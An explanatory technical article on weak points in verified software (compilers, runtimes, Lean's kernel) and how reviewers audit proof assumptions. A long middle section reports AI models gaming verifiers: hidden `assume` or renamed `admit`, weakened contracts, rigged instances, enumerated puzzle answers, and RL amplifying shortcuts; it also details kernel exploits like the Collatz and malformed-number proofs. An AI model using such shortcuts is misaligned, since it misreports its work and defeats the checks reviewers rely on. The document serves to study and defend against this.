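- **The path from a text file to the formal representation of C.** CompCert's developers verified much of the parser and the type checker, but not the preprocessor or *elaboration*, the step that simplifies the program and adds types.

A less obvious problem is that hand-written OCaml functions can remember earlier calls, whereas a function in Rocq always returns the same result for the same argument. For example, if Rocq code calls an outside function that returns the number of times it has been called, it can be proved in Rocq that two calls in a row return equal values, but the running program gets 1 and then 2. CompCert's register allocator, which decides where to keep values in the processor, is an outside function that retains some information between calls. CompCert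 doesn't assume that the allocator's results are correct. Monniaux and Boulmé consider it unlikely that the retained information causes harm but can't rule it out.

They also describe an error that did change programs. A C program defines an array `t` with three bytes. Inside a function, one line defines a new `t` with four bytes and then an array `s` of the same size as `t`. By the C standard, `s` should have four bytes, but CompCert used the outer `t` and gave `s` three. Any proof about the source that relied on the standard's rule would not have held for the executable.

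Two verified components can fail to work together correctly if their proofs interpret C differently. Gernot Heiser, who leads the design of seL4, gives this as a reason not to rely on CompCert for that kernel. seL4's proofs use one formal model of C and CompCert uses another, and nobody can be certain the two agree.

Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing C compilers with Csmith, a generator of random C programs, and reported more than 325 new bugs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

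CompCert had none of the middle-stage bugs that the Csmith study found in every other compiler, according to a passage quoted in *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019). By early 2011, Csmith could not make CompCert's development version produce wrong code, even after about six years of processor time. The bugs that the study had found in CompCert were in its unverified front end, according to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026.

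In later versions of CompCert, Csmith found missing cases in the code for 64-bit integers that made the back end stop with an internal error, according to a comment under Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*. Those failures were inconvenient but did not contradict CompCert's theorem, which applies only when compilation succeeds.

### Dafny's code generators

Dafny's standard compiler has no such proof, and it has to reproduce Dafny's rules in languages whose rules differ. For example, the remainder in Dafny's integer division is never negative, so −7 divided by 2 is −4 with remainder 1, while C# rounds towards zero and gives −3 with remainder −1. If a code generator copied the division sign into C#, a function that Dafny had proved to return −4 would return −3, an error compiler developers call a *miscompilation*.

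Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues built the first framework for fuzzing Dafny at Amazon Web Services and described it in *Testing Dafny (Experience Paper)*. Donaldson, Sheth and colleagues later added two fuzzers, fuzz-d and DafnyFuzz, in *Randomised Testing of the Compiler for a Verification-Aware Programming Language*. fuzz-d mainly compares the results of running the same program in different ways, while DafnyFuzz mainly rewrites programs in ways that should not affect their output.

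*Randomised Testing of the Dafny Compiler* reports that the two tools together found 30 distinct bugs that affected the compiler. The older tool XDsmith could not have found most of them. The 30 include "a number of soundness bugs" but also cases in which the compiler failed, so the total doesn't show how many could have defeated a proof.

Dafny's compiler also changes over time, so a bug-finding campaign can't catch bugs introduced after it ends. *Compiler Fuzzing in Continuous Integration* presents CompFuzzCI, which briefly fuzzes the compiler on every proposed change. CompFuzzCI also searches the project's history for the change that introduced a bug.

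### An overflow in the Lean runtime

Even a perfect compiler produces code that depends on a runtime. In April 2026, a programmer tested this part of the trusted base with lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib. Ten AI agents had written the code and its proofs. The main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than 1 gigabyte returns the original.

The programmer removed the theorems, the documentation and the optional links to zlib's C code, then had a Claude agent look for bugs without telling it that the program had been verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, along with tools that detect memory errors. In 105,823,818 runs, they found no memory errors in the code generated from lean-zip. They found four inputs that caused crashes, and the experiment exposed two bugs.

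The more serious bug was in the runtime function that reserves memory for arrays of bytes. For an array of n bytes, it needs another 24 bytes for a header, so it asks for 24 + n. On a 64-bit machine, that sum wraps around to 0 when it reaches 2⁶⁴:

| Requested length n | 24 + n | Memory the runtime asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,024 | 1,024 bytes |
| 2⁶⁴ − 25 | 2⁶⁴ − 1 | 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, far more than any machine has |
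| 2⁶⁴ − 24 | 2⁶⁴ | 0 bytes |
| 2⁶⁴ − 1 | 2⁶⁴ + 23 | 23 bytes |

Only the 24 largest lengths cause the sum to wrap. For the largest, the runtime requests 23 bytes, which is too few for the header. It then has the operating system read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes from a file into that space, and the file's contents overwrite adjacent memory.

A program would not normally need such a length, but lean-zip read the length from the header of a ZIP file, where an attacker can write any value. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that the bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and that a runtime function for random bytes had the same bug. A fix was awaiting approval when the post was published.

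The second bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which had passed on the unchecked length. If the length stated in a ZIP file is several exabytes, the sum doesn't wrap, but the runtime tries to reserve that much memory, fails and stops the program. The standard `unzip` program avoids this by comparing the stated length with the size of the file. Nobody had proved any theorems about the archive parser, so no failed proof could reveal the bug.

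In lean-zip, a single requirement on the parser, that the length must not exceed the file's size, would have prevented both problems. The main theorem did not rule them out because it covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, and an attacker can supply a file made in some other way. But the runtime would still have been unsafe for other programs that let an outsider choose how much to read.

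The absence of memory errors is impressive, but it is not due to the proofs alone. Lean's type system and memory management protect ordinary Lean code even without proofs, and the agent itself credited the type system. The unverified archive parser had no memory errors of its own either. The error-detection tools checked for unsafe operations, not wrongly decompressed data, so the 105.8 million runs are stronger evidence for memory safety than for the main theorem.

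### A string function with two answers

The Lean runtime bug affected programs but not proofs. In September 2026, Trail of Bits described a fault that could affect both, in `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a function that returns part of a string. For a one-byte piece at a position far beyond the end of the string, the function's logical definition returns an empty string, but the native version, which compiled programs use, returned the entire original.

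An ordinary program with this fault could contradict a theorem about its own output. The `native_decide` tactic could also bring the wrong answer into a proof:

1. Lean's ordinary evaluation proves that the piece is empty.
2. Native evaluation proves that the same piece contains the original text.
3. An empty string therefore equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows.

This is how Trail of Bits obtained its meaningless proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel checked the proof correctly, but the proof relied on a false axiom. Lean's list of the theorem's axioms reveals the problem because it includes one created by `native_decide` in addition to the three standard ones.

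Lean's developers had long known that string functions return meaningless results for invalid positions. In a 2024 Lean community discussion, one participant cited the rule "garbage in, garbage out". Carneiro explained that it was more practical not to require a proof that every position is valid, and that people should not treat the results for invalid positions as useful. This works for programs that never use such positions, but it is not enough for `native_decide`, because a contradiction at a meaningless input damages a proof as much as a contradiction at any other input.

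In December 2025, a member of the Lean community had already reported a similar problem with an array function. Eric Wieser replied that `native_decide` was well known to have soundness bugs, but that people should still report each one they find. A developer proposed a fix within half an hour.

The string function took longer to fix because it had two faults. A developer proposed a fix for its unsafe use of memory about 90 minutes after Trail of Bits reported it, and the project accepted the fix about 90 minutes later. The native version could still disagree with the logical definition, and another developer corrected that five days after the report. All stable versions up to 4.33.1 have the problem, and 4.34.0-rc1 contains the correction.

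## How have AI authors used these openings?

Suppose an AI model wrote the header parser and gave `read` the false contract that it always returns all 16 bytes. The model may have got the system call wrong, as Verdi's developers did with `recv`. It may have failed to prove the parser correct under an accurate contract, and then written one that let the proof pass. Or it may have written a false contract to get a faulty parser past a reviewer. The contract looks the same in all three cases, and Verus or Dafny treats it the same way.

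AI models have made honest errors of this kind, and they have often taken shortcuts to satisfy a checker. Deliberate concealment is much harder to establish. Some AI outputs are written in a way that hides what they do, but a search that keeps whatever passes the checker can produce such outputs without any intent to hide. To show concealment, an investigator would need evidence from outside the code, such as the model's instructions and a record of its work. None of the cases below has enough of that evidence to settle the question.

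### The vericoding benchmark

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed early account of these shortcuts in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*. "Vericoding" is their word for having a language model write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications (7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus). The main results come from giving about 6,900 of these to nine models.

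| Language | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The headline rates are therefore higher than a user of any one of these 2025 models would have seen. Each model had five attempts at most tasks. The researchers reported another 4,006 Lean tasks separately because those tasks had weaker specifications, which allowed more trivial solutions.

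For each task, a model receives a file with holes where the code and proof belong, and returns text for each hole. A script first searches that text for known ways to bypass the prover. Dafny, Verus or Lean then checks the completed file, and the task counts as solved only if the script and the prover both accept it. Otherwise the model gets the error messages and tries again. A rejected shortcut therefore uses up one attempt, but the model learns what the script rejected.

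Bursuc and colleagues wrote the script using known tricks and others that they saw during their experiments. They discuss four kinds of cheating:

- The model turns off the check with `sorry` or by assuming `false`. The prover can also be set to reject such proofs.
- The model replaces a postcondition with `true`, which any program satisfies. The researchers prevented this by not letting models edit the specification.
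- The model copies the program out of the specification, which sometimes defines the right answer by computing it. In Dafny and Verus, the researchers partly prevented this with *ghost* functions, which proofs can use but running code can't.
- The model opens a comment in one hole and closes it in a later one, which turns the specification between them into a comment. The researchers expected this trick, but no model tried it.

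Copying from the specification is the least clear case. Bursuc and colleagues expect models to take hints from specifications and think specification writers are responsible for revealing less.

To check whether the script had missed any cheating, the researchers read five randomly chosen accepted solutions for each language and data source, about 120 in total. They found no further cheating, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. If 2 percent of the accepted solutions had contained a shortcut that the script missed, a sample of 120 would still have included none of them about 9 percent of the time.

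About 9 percent of the specifications in the sample were too weak, and another 15 percent were poor translations. Language models had translated many of the tasks from one verification language to another, and sometimes lost part of the meaning. As a second check, a language model compared each translation with the original, but it missed some of these errors. Human authors had written some of the weak specifications.

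Nearly a quarter of the inspected successes proved something other than what the task's author had intended, and none used a shortcut that the script had missed. The models that solved these tasks did nothing wrong, because a trivial program was enough to satisfy a trivial specification. At least in this benchmark, mistakes in the specifications were a bigger problem than cheating that the script failed to catch.

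### Shortcuts in later benchmarks

The simplest shortcut is to assume exactly what the proof should establish. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) gives an example from a model's Verus code, a function that reports whether every number in a list is below a threshold. Its loop returns `false` as soon as it finds a number that is too large. After the loop, the model added an assumption that every number is below the threshold, which is what Verus should have checked.

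The loop in this example is correct, and Verus could have proved it with a suitable loop invariant. But Verus would also have accepted a loop that skipped the last number, because the assumption doesn't depend on how the loop works. In a project that generates proofs for training, a shortcut that passes also becomes an example for the next model to imitate. The researchers therefore check the model's version against the original file for added assumptions, and they also check that the model hasn't changed the specification.

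Such a comparison depends on recognising assumptions. *TLA-Verus* (2026) describes shortcuts that a simple text search could miss, such as importing `admit` under another name or putting `assume` inside a macro. A model can also state a false lemma and either tell Verus to skip its proof or declare it an axiom, and Verus then reports no errors. Lynette, an existing tool, does not catch unproved steps inside proofs because its designers chose to let agents prove lemmas however they like.

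An agent can also pass without adding an assumption, by changing the program into one that is easier to verify or by weakening its contract. *SeVerus* (2026) counts a task as solved only if a separate checker finds that the executable code is byte-for-byte identical to the original and that every precondition and postcondition is unchanged. The checker also looks for assumptions in everything the proof depends on, including helper functions the agent added, because an agent could otherwise move the unproved step into a helper and leave the main proof looking complete. Even a complete proof may not be the agent's own work, since the source projects are public and an agent with internet access might download the proof it is supposed to write.

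In one set-up of *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), the prompt gives a general coding agent little information about verification but firmly instructs it not to use `assume` or `admit` and not to change the code or contracts. The agent is also told to run a cheat checker before it finishes and to fix anything illegal. These precautions show that the benchmark's designers were worried about cheating, but not how often agents would have cheated without them.

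*Vero* (2026), which asks agents to build whole verified repositories, does give a count. Its grader rejected 368 specification outcomes at one stage, apparently the one that compares each proof's axioms with an approved list. Four projects accounted for 232 of them:

| Project | Rejected outcomes |
|---|---|
| base58 | 67 |
| verified_bitmasks | 60 |
| reedsolo | 53 |
| sortedcontainers | 52 |

*Vero* notes that the rejections were concentrated in projects with large finite domains, where a claim covers many cases, but a finite number. A tempting way to prove such a claim is to have the computer try every case, which Lean's `native_decide` does by adding an extra axiom. Many of the rejected proofs may have used this tactic, which is normal in Lean but was not allowed by the benchmark, and their conclusions may well be true. So 368 is not a count of the times an agent tried to deceive the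 grader.

*Vero* also checks for a shortcut that adds no suspicious axiom. Lean finds the implementation of common operations, such as an equality test, by looking up an *instance* for the type. An agent could supply an instance that always gives the same answer and raise its priority so that Lean uses it instead of the standard library's. The grader counts an instance as a cheat if it has both a constant answer and a raised priority. If it has only one of these, a language model reads the surrounding code and decides. The grader also looks for agents that prove a theorem about one function and run another, which Lean's `implemented_by` allows.

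In some projects, shortcuts and honest errors are hard to tell apart. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) describes agents verifying a group of similar Rust implementations against a shared specification. Some of the resulting specifications were too weak. `assume` statements hid the problem, as did lemmas that Verus reported as verified even though they relied on unverified functions. The paper treats this mainly as a problem of specification quality and proposes reusable instructions that tell a general-purpose agent to keep its assumptions few and explicit.

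### Why training strengthens what the filter misses

Training can change how often a model takes shortcuts, which a benchmark only measures. In *reinforcement learning*, a training program collects many attempts from a model, scores each one, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A verifier is convenient for scoring because it needs no human judge. But if an attempt scores 1 for passing and 0 for failing, a shortcut that passes scores the same as a real proof.

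A simplified calculation shows what follows. Suppose a model uses a shortcut in 1 percent of its attempts and tries to write a real proof in the rest. The real attempts succeed 30 percent of the time, while the shortcut always passes. If each round of training makes a method more common in proportion to its success rate, then:

> New ratio of shortcuts to real attempts = old ratio × (shortcut's pass rate ÷ real attempts' pass rate)

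The ratio starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, each round. The table compares this with what happens if a filter catches 90 percent of the shortcuts.

| Rounds | Shortcuts, with no filter and 30% real success | Shortcuts, with filter and 30% real success | Shortcuts, with filter and 5% real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 4 | 55% | Below 0.1% | 14% |
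| 8 | 99% | Below 0.1% | 72% |

With the filter, a shortcut passes 10 percent of the time. An honest attempt passes more often than that on the easier tasks and less often on the harder ones. The same filter can therefore eliminate shortcuts in one training run and let them take over in another. Real training is more complicated, but similarly, a shortcut must pass more often than an honest attempt to become a problem.

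Real filters also miss some kinds of shortcut more often than others. A filter that searches for the word `assume` might catch every plain use and miss every renamed one. Training then suppresses the plain form and rewards the renamed one, so the shortcuts that remain are the hardest to find. They can look like deliberate concealment even if training favoured them only because they scored well.

Any system that improves by keeping whatever the verifier accepts is vulnerable to weakened specifications. Bursuc and colleagues describe one such system, AlphaVerus, which repeatedly translates Dafny programs into Verus and uses the verifier's feedback to improve. An accepted translation with a weakened specification would be a bad example to learn from, even if its proof were sound.

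*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect with logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and says which trains go east. The model should find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker only tests whether the rule gives the right answer for those trains, so a model can also pass by naming every train that goes east.

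To tell general rules from shortcuts that list names, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and tested the same answer again, since only a general rule still works after the change. GPT-5 and its relatives and Olmo 3, which were trained with this kind of automatic reward, produced shortcuts. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which the researchers classify as trained without it, produced none. Of the 498 shortcuts, 458 were in the harder half of the puzzles. GPT-5-mini produced none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at the highest.

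These models differ in many ways besides their training, so the comparison alone can't show that the reward was the cause. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model and changed only the checker. The copy trained with the weak checker began to do better on it than on the renamed puzzles, and the gap kept growing. The copy trained with the renaming test showed almost no gap. This is much stronger evidence that the reward was the cause, although it comes from a single kind of puzzle.

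Some of GPT-5's answers put the list of names inside what looked like a general rule. Helff and colleagues think this suggests pressure to hide the shortcut as well as to find it. But the answers could have taken this form because the task asked for a rule, so they don't show that GPT-5 was trying to deceive.

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) deliberately put bugs into small programs that check arithmetic answers, structured commands and code, and wrote a stricter version of each. The faulty arithmetic checker accepted any response whose first number was right, even if the final answer was wrong, and it passed 83 percent of the wrong answers he generated.

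A simple search that kept high-scoring answers and varied them reached an average reward of 0.97 from the faulty checker, but only 15 percent of its answers satisfied the strict checker. When the search used the strict checker, both figures were 76 percent. Another search received only the faulty checker's accept or reject result for each answer. In 94 of 100 runs, it took at most two tries to find a wrong answer that passed.

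Ray planted these bugs and supplied a fixed set of answer templates, so his figures don't indicate how often real checkers have such faults. They show how little feedback a search needs to find one. He also warns that a stricter checker can reject good answers because it accepts fewer formats. Similarly, in verified code, a filter that banned every unproved contract would block many shortcuts, but it would also prevent an honest developer from writing one for `read`.

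Neither of these studies trained a model against Dafny, Verus or Lean. A model may already have exploited bugs in one of these verifiers during training, but the evidence is thin. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two people who work with formal methods and sign as Max and Thomas discuss this risk. Max says it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the Lean soundness bugs it reported by looking for them, or whether some turned up because models exploited them in training.

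### The Collatz "disproof"

The most striking public case involves the Collatz conjecture, a famous mathematical problem, but it exposed a fault in a tool that also checks code. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly apply one rule: halve the number if it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

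On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar, a co-author of the verified proof checker Candle, published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, and Lean reported that it depended on no axioms. Lean's kernel wrongly accepted it, and so did a slightly out-of-date version of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of `False` and reported the fault as issue 14576. According to the Lean developers' postmortem, quoted in skybrian-links, they had a fix ready an hour after the report. The Lean Language Reference dates the corrected version, 4.32.2, to the same day, 28 July. On 2 August, Brossard (2026) warned a security mailing list in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that no stable release contained the fix, which conflicts with the Lean Language Reference's date for 4.32.2.

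The fault was in how the kernel handled *nested* definitions, in which a new data type appears inside another type. For example, a programmer might define a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees. The kernel creates a simplified helper type to process such a definition. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its data used, the helper type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. An invalid expression there could lead to a proof of `False`.

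Ordinary Lean source could not trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that reads the source checks those parameters and rejects the expression. An author had to use a metaprogram to send the definition directly to the kernel. The fix adds the missing check to the kernel.

nanoda did check the position that Lean's kernel overlooked, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression took a field from a record, nanoda did not verify the name of the record's type. Jeremy Chen had reported this, and a fix was in place about a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug. The Collatz proof used an expression that suited both faults: Lean's kernel never looked at it, and the old nanoda looked at it and accepted it.

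That is why a second checker didn't help here. If two checkers have unrelated bugs, an accidental mistake is very unlikely to get past both, but an author who can choose the expression only has to find one that does. The Lean developers still recommend independent checkers, since a false proof then has to exploit two bugs. They advise anyone checking potentially malicious proofs to keep both programs up to date.

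Explanations differ on how both bugs ended up in the same proof. According to the postmortem, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the public report about nanoda. Breitner suspects that stronger models explain it. These explanations can overlap, since a strong model could have found the Lean bug by itself and learned about the nanoda bug from the report.

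Max gives a different account of the publication, in which Kumar found the Lean bug and used it "cheekily" in the launch of his company, which uses Candle. On his account, a person knowingly published a false proof to make a point about proof checkers. Lean's release notes also credit Kumar with discovering the bug, and Gopinathan with reporting it, but Brossard credits Gopinathan with the discovery and Kumar with the exploit.

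If Kumar asked a model for a way to fool Lean, the model did what he wanted. If he asked for a real disproof and received this one, the case is a serious example of a model taking a shortcut. We can't tell which happened from the finished proof, because it is the same in both cases. We would need to know what Kumar asked for and what the model did at each step.

### Does an AI author change the problem?

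Max has bet Thomas $256 that, within a year of their post, someone will publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator and survives at least 48 hours of discussion by experienced Lean programmers. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement being proved. Kumar's proof would not have won the bet. Max says everyone who reviewed it, including Anthropic's Claude, could see that it was a cheat.

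Max mainly argues that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, and that Lean is an obvious tool for training them. Thomas agrees that models will cheat and that people will find more bugs in Lean, but he is betting that reviewers will notice.

The amount of code makes their job harder. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. Someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to read it all. The organisation that develops Lean ran the proof through the checker and expressed "full confidence" in the result the next day.

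Nobody needs to read all those lines of proof if the kernel works, because the kernel checks them. People still have to read the theorem and the definitions it uses. Verified software usually gives them much more to read, because every library model is a claim that the verifier can't check. Cryspen's developers needed five unproved facts for the function that counts zeros. An agent that described 100 library functions in the same way would give a reviewer 500 such facts to check. Most would probably be true and nearly all would look plausible, so a false one would be easy to miss.

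AI models can also keep trying much longer than people can. No programmer would write 10,000 wrong versions of a function until a verifier bug let one through. *SeVerus* caps each agent's attempt at $5, so 10,000 attempts under that cap would cost at most $50,000, and each attempt can include many runs of the verifier.

Most of the shortcuts in these benchmarks, however, are easy to spot if someone looks, because an added `assume`, a `sorry` or a changed postcondition is visible in the source. Thomas argues that even deeper attacks on Lean tend to leave signs, because they need unusual commands that programmers can search for. In the Collatz case, the faulty definition produces an error before it reaches the kernel if it is written as ordinary source code, and Lean's interactive display fails when someone tries to inspect it. Reviewers can also export a suspicious proof as plain data and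 examine it in many ways without running the author's code.

I find this convincing for a short Lean proof that experts already have a reason to distrust.

It is weaker for a small exploit inside a huge project, a case that worries Thomas himself because language models can easily produce 100 million lines of code. Dafny and Verus also give reviewers less to inspect because they don't export a proof.

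Human authors leave the same kinds of gaps. A benchmark would count the false lemma in libcrux as a shortcut if an AI agent had written it. Kernel bugs aren't new either. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a response to the Collatz case, points out that soundness bugs have turned up in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

AI authors have not introduced a new kind of hole in verified code, but a model trained on whether the verifier accepts its code is more likely to make the mistakes that the verifier fails to catch. A person who misunderstands `read` makes that mistake whether or not it helps the proof, and a good verifier will often expose the consequences. The verified protocols in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar have a good record, but their human developers were not selected in this way, so that record is weak evidence about code from such a model. Leonardo de Moura, who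 created Lean, expects more cases like Kumar's. Brossard quotes him as saying that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

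## How do reviewers find and track the assumptions?

Before relying on verified code, a reviewer needs to know what its proofs assume. The reviewer can start with a text search for `assume`, but many verifiers have a command or option that works better.

### Lean's axiom list

In Lean, a reviewer writes `#print axioms` followed by the name of a theorem. Lean follows the proof through every lemma it uses and prints the axioms it reaches. Lean's guide to validating proofs explains how to read the result:

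| Axiom in the list | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `propext`, `Quot.sound`, `Classical.choice` | Standard axioms of Lean's logic, which the guide calls benign |
| `sorryAx` | The theorem, or something it depends on, has an unfinished proof |
| `Lean.trustCompiler`, or since version 4.29.0 an axiom for one particular computation | The proof relies on the result of compiled code |
| Any other name | Somebody declared an axiom, and the theorem is only as good as that axiom |

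Suppose a lemma about `fetch_header`, the parser function from earlier, contains `sorry`. The proofs of its callers look complete in the editor, but the list for the parser's main theorem includes `sorryAx`. The list doesn't show where the gap is, so the reviewer may have to run the command on one lemma after another to find it.

The list of axioms covers only the proof, not the compiled program. Suppose a developer writes a Lean definition of `read` that always returns 16 bytes, then uses `extern` to attach a C function that makes the real system call. The parser's proof uses the Lean definition, so it needs no axiom about `read`, and the list may show only the three standard axioms. But the compiled parser calls the C function, which may return 10 bytes. If the developer had instead declared the false claim about `read` as an axiom, its name would have appeared in the list.

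Besides the list of axioms, anyone reviewing a Lean program needs a list of the places where `extern` or `implemented_by` substitutes other code. Even an empty axiom list can't rule out a kernel bug, since the Collatz "disproof" had an empty list and relied on such a bug.

### Listing assumptions in Rocq, Dafny, Verus and F\*

Rocq's `Print Assumptions` also lists the axioms a theorem depends on, including those left by `Admitted`. It reports some cases where a developer has turned off a kernel check, such as the termination check for recursive functions. Like Lean's command, it covers only the proof. If a programmer tells Rocq to replace an ordinary function with a string of OCaml code during extraction, the command doesn't report it, because the replacement adds no axiom.

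Dafny's `audit` command scans a program's source and lists items that could weaken the verifier's result, such as `assume` statements, lemmas marked as axioms and external methods with contracts. The list is useful to a reviewer who wants an inventory of the whole project, but it doesn't show which proofs rely on each item. It also gives a true contract for an external method such as `read` the same kind of entry as a false one.

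Verus's `--no-cheating` option turns unproved assumptions into errors. It works well for a benchmark task or a purely computational library. It is harder to use on a program that reads from a network, because somebody has to assume a contract for the system call. One solution is to put such contracts in a small separate package and apply the option to everything else. The reviewer must then read that package and the assumed contracts in vstd that the program uses.

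F\* can report uses of `assume`, `admit` and similar escape hatches as warnings or errors. It also helps to check F\* code for interface files that have no matching implementation, because that is how the libcrux axioms got in. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) reports about forty axioms in one such file.

### Checking code from an untrusted author

All these commands run inside a system that the code's author may have been able to change. Lean's guide separates honest authors, who make mistakes, from malicious ones, who try to mislead. It places unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs in the malicious group, which is a sensible default even if there was no intent to mislead.

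The guide recommends progressively stronger checks. The tool lean4checker reruns the kernel on the proofs that Lean stored during a build, which catches metaprograms that added a theorem without having it checked. For high-risk cases, the guide recommends comparator, which the Lean developers built for a series of AI mathematics competitions.

Comparator starts from a file that a human controls, called the challenge. It contains the theorem to be proved, with the proof missing. A separate settings file names the permitted axioms. The tool then does the following:

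1. It builds the challenge and the submission in a sandbox, which limits what the author's code can do to the computer.
2. It exports both in a text format.
3. It checks that every definition used in the theorem's statement is the same in both.
4. It rejects the submission if the proof uses an axiom that isn't on the permitted list.
5. It runs the submission through Lean's kernel and, if the user has turned this on, through nanoda as well.

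The third step matters because a submission could keep the theorem's wording but change what the words mean. If the theorem is that the parser returns "the correct length", an author could redefine "correct length" so that every number qualifies.

Comparator's guarantees hold only if the challenge and everything it imports are trustworthy, the sandbox works and at least one of the kernels used is correct. The reviewer must also not have compiled the submission beforehand, because compiling Lean code can run programs its author wrote, which could have altered the challenge.

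For verified software, the author usually supplies the program as well as the proof, so the challenge has to leave a definition open. Comparator allows this, but its README warns that many such challenges are easy to game. In one example, a submission must fill a blank with a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a submission can fill the blank with the hypothesis itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself, which doesn't settle whether it is true. The README therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever a definition is open. For the parser, that person would look for a program that satisfies the specification trivially.

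The benchmark lean-eval applies the same division to whole files. Solvers write in a submission file and any helper files they add. They are not supposed to edit the challenge, the settings, the build file or a short bridge file that specifies which theorem comparator checks.

### SafeVerify and the malformed number

SafeVerify is an independent tool that works in a similar way. It compares a target file with a submission, replays both through the kernel, and requires each theorem and definition in the target to reappear in the submission with the same name and type. By default it permits only the three standard axioms. A finished definition must also keep the same body, but if a finished function `g` calls an unfinished function `f`, SafeVerify treats `g` as unfinished too and lets the submission rewrite `g`.

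SafeVerify doesn't check for `implemented_by` or `extern`. Its README suggests searching the source for them, which brings the reviewer back to the second list.

SafeVerify differs from comparator mainly in how it reads a submission. It loads Lean's compiled `.olean` files directly into memory. This difference mattered in January 2026, when *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presented a meaningless proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that passed both SafeVerify and lean4checker, though comparator rejected it. The proof's axiom list contained a single standard axiom.

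The proof used a metaprogram to give the kernel a malformed object labelled as a whole number. No safe Lean code could have produced it. The kernel has fast built-in routines for comparing whole numbers, and they returned contradictory results for this one, which made any statement provable. An `.olean` file can store the malformed object unchanged, so SafeVerify passed it on to the kernel. Comparator wrote the object out as text and read it back in, which turned it into an ordinary number, so the proof failed.

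SafeVerify's developer published a fix about five and a half hours after Hanson's post. The tool bans definitions marked `unsafe`, so it should already have rejected the submission, but it checked for them after a replay step that had skipped them. The fixed version checks before that step.

Henrik Böving, who develops comparator, argued in the same discussion that this number was only one example. He said an attacker could almost certainly build other malformed files, and the kernel can't inspect every piece of memory it touches, so the only consistent defence is not to load such files. If he is right, SafeVerify's fix stops this attack but doesn't remove the general weakness. Another participant, Vlad Tsyrklevich, wondered who apart from AI companies needed protection against malicious proofs. He was more worried that opening someone's proof in an editor runs their code on the reader's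 computer. Reviewers of AI-written submissions have reason to care about both risks.

Isolation also takes time. Axiom's *verify_proof* service skips isolation to handle more proofs. Its documentation acknowledges that a creative adversary can get an invalid proof accepted, and directs users with untrusted code to slower tools.

Even the strongest of these checks depends on the kernel. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe a system in which AI provers complete proofs about cryptographic Rust code. Since Lean's kernel checks each proof, they write, "AI output cannot compromise soundness". That holds for a prover that makes ordinary mistakes, but two months later the same kernel accepted the Collatz "disproof". According to the Lean Language Reference, the Lean developers will invest in more independent checkers. Even a correct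 kernel would not check the translation from Rust to Lean, which Aeneas or hax performs in this pipeline.

### Kobeissi's five failure types

Comparator can reject an unapproved axiom, but most of the faults in libcrux and hpke-rs were in code that did not appear in any proof. Kobeissi sorts the thirteen vulnerabilities he reports into five types of failure at the boundary between proved and unproved code. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarizes them. The summary gives few examples, so several matches in the right-hand column below are only likely.

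| Type of failure | Fault that fits it |
|---|---|
| A platform's instructions behave differently from the model | Mismatched byte order between processor versions |
| Code that calls the verified functions omits a check or mishandles an error | The wrapper that crashed on a malformed message |
| The specification is consistent but leaves out something that users need | ECDSA signatures with a second valid form |
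| Code that joins verified parts together contains a simple mistake | The ML-DSA check that tested the wrong count |
| The specification or proof is itself wrong | The multiplication that ignored one number |

The types are useful because reviewers need to look in a different place for each one. A list of axioms would help mainly with the last type and sometimes with the first. Someone has to know how people will use the signatures to find the third type.

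Kobeissi also proposes a four-step audit that needs only a text editor and ordinary command-line tools. The reviewer first identifies which annotations exclude code from translation and which modules the build accepts without full checking. In libcrux's ML-DSA code, this step reveals the unchecked signing and verification modules.

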